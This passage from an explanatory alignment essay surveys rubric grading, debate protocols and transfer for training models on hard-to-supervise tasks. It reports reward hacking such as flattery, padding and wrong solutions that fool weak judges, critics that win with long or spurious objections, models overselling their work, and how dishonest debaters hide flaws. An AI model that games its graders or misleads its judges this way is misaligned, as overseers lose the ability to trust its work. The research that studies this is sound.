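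Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to detect the problem without outside checkers. They let the trained model see the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without seeing the rubric. This likelihood rises as long as training is teaching the model what the rubric asks for. With the weak grader, it stopped rising at about the same point as real quality, while the grader's score kept rising. The method helps developers decide when to stop training, but it can't reveal what the rubric left out.

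*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and padding as common exploits, and plants known biases in a grader to study how a model learns to use them. Leike suggests repeatedly revising a rubric until it is hard to cheat, which would deal with these exploits. This works less well for omissions, because someone has to notice what is missing before they can add a rubric item for it.

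### Debate

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to judge work that is too complex for a person to check. Two equally capable AI systems argue about an answer, a person or a weaker model decides which is right, and training rewards the winner. The researchers hoped that winning would be easier for the system defending the truth.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a programming example. One AI proposes a large change to a program, and a second AI claims that a function in it returns a wrong value. The first AI traces the calculation step by step. The second replies that one step uses a library that doesn't work as the first AI assumed. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second says that the documentation describes another version. The judge then only has to check which version is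 installed, without reading the whole change.

A critic can narrow an argument of a million steps down to a single mistaken step in 20 halvings, but only if it knows each time which half contains the mistake.

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that this often fails. They ran debates with people as debaters and judges, partly on physics questions, and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal flaw that nobody could locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

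A dishonest debater can do this without knowing where the flaw is. The debater picks a claim that would support the false answer and has about an even chance of being true, assumes it, and repeats. After ten such claims, if they are independent, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one is false. The honest debater can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere, which a dishonest debater could also say about a long, correct argument. If one step in a thousand is wrong and the judge can check only ten, the judge finds the mistake 1% of the time and otherwise sees ten correct steps, as with a correct argument.

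Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust a debate only if the argument is short enough to search for mistakes, or strong enough to hold despite several of them. They thought many important decisions could not be justified by either kind of argument. An expert may have good reasons for a belief, based on long experience, but be unable to turn them into a short series of steps a layperson could check.

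### Betting against an estimate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a protocol in which the critic no longer has to find the mistake. The protocol has a prover, Alice, and an estimator, Bob.

1. Alice says whether a claim is true, and Bob gives his probability that it is.
2. Alice splits the claim into a few subclaims that together would settle it.
3. Bob estimates how likely each combination of true and false subclaims is.
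4. Alice picks one subclaim and bets that Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
5. They split that subclaim in the same way and continue until one is simple enough for a person to judge.

In the last round, the rewards depend on Bob's probability p that the subclaim is true and the person's verdict v, which is 1 for true and 0 for false. Alice earns v − p for betting that p was too low and p − v for betting that it was too high. Bob's reward is the negative of Alice's. Smaller rewards in earlier rounds depend on whether Bob's estimates are consistent from one round to the next. Alice also gains at the start if Bob's estimate supports her claim.

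Suppose Alice wants to convince the judge that a very large number is prime when it is really the product of two primes. She divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and says that none of them contains it. Both players can quickly check that the number isn't prime, but finding a factor would take far too long. In an ordinary debate, Bob would have to say which range contains the factor. Here he can say that each of Alice's ten statements is 90% likely to be true but that exactly one must be false. Her conclusion is then false, and she gains nothing at the start. If she picks a range at random and bets that 90% is too low for that statement, she wins 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so her average gain is zero.

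Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can limit a dishonest Alice in this way using an amount of computation comparable to hers. An honest Alice can also win, but only if the AI can answer every subclaim in her argument correctly and the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims can have only a limited effect on the conclusion.

The number ρ measures stability. If each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing. Suppose two-thirds of a large set of studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. An argument with ten steps that must all be correct has a ρ of 10, because a 1% chance of error in each could add up to 10%. If the players split the claim d times, the theorem guarantees an honest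 Alice an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1). With three splits, that is 1/256 for the drug example and only 1/10,000 for the ten-step argument, which would be a very weak training signal.

If a true claim has no stable argument, the protocol rejects it. This is safer than accepting a false claim, but it could rule out some useful safety cases. For example, an argument that an AI can't escape because every exit is blocked fails if a single exit is open. Bob's effort also grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each split. Going from five subclaims to ten increases that factor from about 33,000 to about a billion.

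Three of the paper's authors found and corrected an error in the original main theorem's definition of stability. The result now applies to an idealised debate in which a person always answers the final question correctly. Experiments are needed to measure how well real judges do.

### How real judges do

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recorded 507 human judgements in experiments on little-known scientific and technological developments. They gave about half the judges a wrong general belief about the topic at the start. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy had no clear effect.

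The improvement is large, but the judges were choosing between two answers, so they started below the 50% expected from guessing and finished somewhat above it. The paper also reports that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but its statistical test showed no evidence of a difference.

Carro and colleagues raised the accuracy of groups of AI judges from 45.8% to 65.3% by giving members' votes different weights. Discussion was less reliable. When judges of the same type discussed a case, a minority with the right answer gave way more often than a minority with the wrong one, even if its members had been more confident. In mixed groups, minorities with the wrong answer gave way more often.

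Debate had inconsistent effects on single AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. These models started with much more knowledge relevant to the questions than the human judges had, so there was less room for improvement. The result still matters for training because people can't judge millions of debates, so developers would have to use models for most of them.

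Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested debate training at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They chose mathematics problems so that they could measure real accuracy, but hid the correct answers from training. A model solved each problem, a copy of the model criticised the solution, and a weaker model voted eight times on whether the answer was right. For example, if six votes supported the solver, it earned a reward of 0.75 and the critic earned 0.25.

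| Training signal | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Weaker model judges the solution alone | 72.6% |
| Weaker model also reads a critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the first and last rows. The difference after accuracy peaked is more important. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak for many more training steps. This stability would be valuable on fuzzy tasks, where a developer without correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and stop training then.

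This result depended on a word limit for the critic. Without one, the critic's objections grew longer until it won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards longer text. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but also stopped the critic from explaining complicated objections. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training probably leads players to fool the judge by default unless developers restrict them. They also describe another 2026 study in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

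In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, a weaker judge was easier to exploit, though a rebuttal from the solver compensated for this. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of oversight in four games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given difference in ability, but success fell in every game as the supervised system became stronger.

### Combining answers that depend on each other

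Bowkis and colleagues, including Irving, doubt that debate can yet handle an overall safety assessment. Even when the assessment is split into smaller questions, some still require judgement, such as how far results from a deliberately misaligned model apply to a real one. Splitting still helps if each question is easier than the original, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research.

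Their larger objection is that existing protocols have no good way to combine the answers. Debate normally treats the subclaims as steps in a deduction, each true or false, but the answers in a safety assessment are probabilities whose errors may be correlated.

Bob's estimates in the newer protocol partly account for dependence between subclaims, because he can say that two of them will probably be true or false together. But he can only do this for a few subclaims at a time, and the rule for combining them must be given in advance. A person must also answer the last question correctly. If the question is whether a whole theory of model behaviour is right, there may be no small, checkable fact that settles it.

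Bowkis and colleagues propose reducing the number of answers instead. An agent would replace a large body of research with a few new studies that keep as much of its information as possible. Developers could score these studies by how well a second agent predicts the original conclusions from them alone. This score can serve as a training objective, and people could read the new studies. But it rewards preserving the original conclusions, including any that are wrong.

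### Transfer from checkable tasks

Developers could also leave the hard task unscored and train on related tasks that they can score. One main form of this is weak-to-strong generalisation, where a student outperforms its weak teacher, as in the PGR experiments. The other is easy-to-hard generalisation, where a model learns from easy problems that people can check and then solves harder ones that they can't.

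The Google DeepMind experiment is also a small test of weak-to-strong learning. The judge itself solved 66.7% of the new problems. The model being trained started slightly below that, learned only from the judge's verdicts, and reached 72.6% even without debate. It already had abilities that poor supervision could bring out, but further training on the same verdicts made it worse.

The reporter in the SmartVault example relies on honesty transferring from easy cases to hard ones. In Greenblatt's experience, models oversell their work mostly on harder tasks. This is a reason for caution, although he suspects that bad grading of those tasks is a major cause of the overselling.

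Skills can transfer between fields. Goel and colleagues trained one model only on medical research goals. Three leading models graded its plans, which improved by 15% for machine-learning goals and by 17.5% for goals from a broad collection of scientific preprints. On the preprint goals, it also beat the model trained on that collection. The model seems to have learned something general about planning, but the task and the style of grading were the same in each field.

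Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects much broader transfer. Bowkis and colleagues cite his February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel for the view that reinforcement learning on a growing range of mostly checkable tasks will also improve performance on other tasks, including those that are hard to supervise. For example, models already write well, although no program can check whether an essay is good.

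Bowkis and colleagues reply that writing is fuzzy but easy to supervise. People can tell good prose from bad, and developers have trained models on those judgements or on critiques by other models. Better writing from models therefore doesn't show that they learned it from training on mathematics and code. If the improvement came from judgements and critiques instead, it gives no reason to expect the same success on hard-to-supervise tasks, where human feedback is unreliable.

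Evidence from training and from research trials is mixed. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes a study that used correct answers for closed problems and rubrics for open questions. The combination did better than either signal alone, so the checkable problems helped but didn't replace the rubrics. In the shadow evaluations, the engineering was strong and the experiments were weak, which is consistent with checkable skills improving faster than research judgement. However, two papers aren't enough to show how much that judgement had improved since earlier models.

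A cleaner test would train one copy of a model further in mathematics and code, leave another unchanged, and have experts grade both on the same research tasks without knowing which was which. If the copy with extra training did better only at the engineering, Amodei's view would lose support. If it also chose better experiments, the case for broad transfer would be much stronger, at least for work that experts can judge.

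A reader of Leike's post argued that transfer might become less reliable once models do work that no person has done. Today's models learn the connection between checkable work and good judgement partly from human examples, such as mathematicians explaining their proofs in ordinary language. No such examples will exist for the new work, and the connection will depend more on people's preferences.

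Leike reports that his team at Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025. This shows that one of the best-equipped groups had no working alternative to transfer, but it doesn't refute Amodei, because the team was mainly trying to improve supervision. If Leike is right that the fuzzy tasks with known answers don't benefit from reasoning, they are a poor test of transfer, because planning an experiment or writing a safety case presumably does benefit. A method's success or failure on those tasks might therefore not predict whether it helps with real research.

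Suppose developers want a model to design experiments that reveal whether another model is honest. Bowkis and colleagues suggest training it to predict the results of existing honesty tests. Both tasks seem to require understanding why models behave as they do. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the model will learn to predict the results of bad tests. To find out whether the training worked, developers need either a theory that predicts how skills transfer or a way to judge the experiments the model designs, which they lacked at the start.

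Developers can get partial evidence of transfer from questions that experts can judge but other people can't. They would train a model with help from non-experts, then have experts mark the result. They could also use research completed after the model's training data cutoff. Both approaches test transfer only within current human knowledge.

### Which missing part each method replaces

| Method | Missing part | Replacement | Main way it fails |
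|---|---|---|---|
| Human preference | Specification | People's choices between answers, which a reward model learns to predict | A persuasive mistake beats a correct answer |
| Rubrics | Specification and checker | Weighted items and a model that marks them | The rubric omits something, or the grader accepts too little |
| Debate | Checker | An opponent who directs a weaker judge to the point in dispute | Nobody can locate the mistake, or a player learns to fool the judge |
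| Transfer | Environment in which to practise and score the real task | A related task that developers can check and repeat | The skill doesn't carry over, and nobody can measure that it hasn't |
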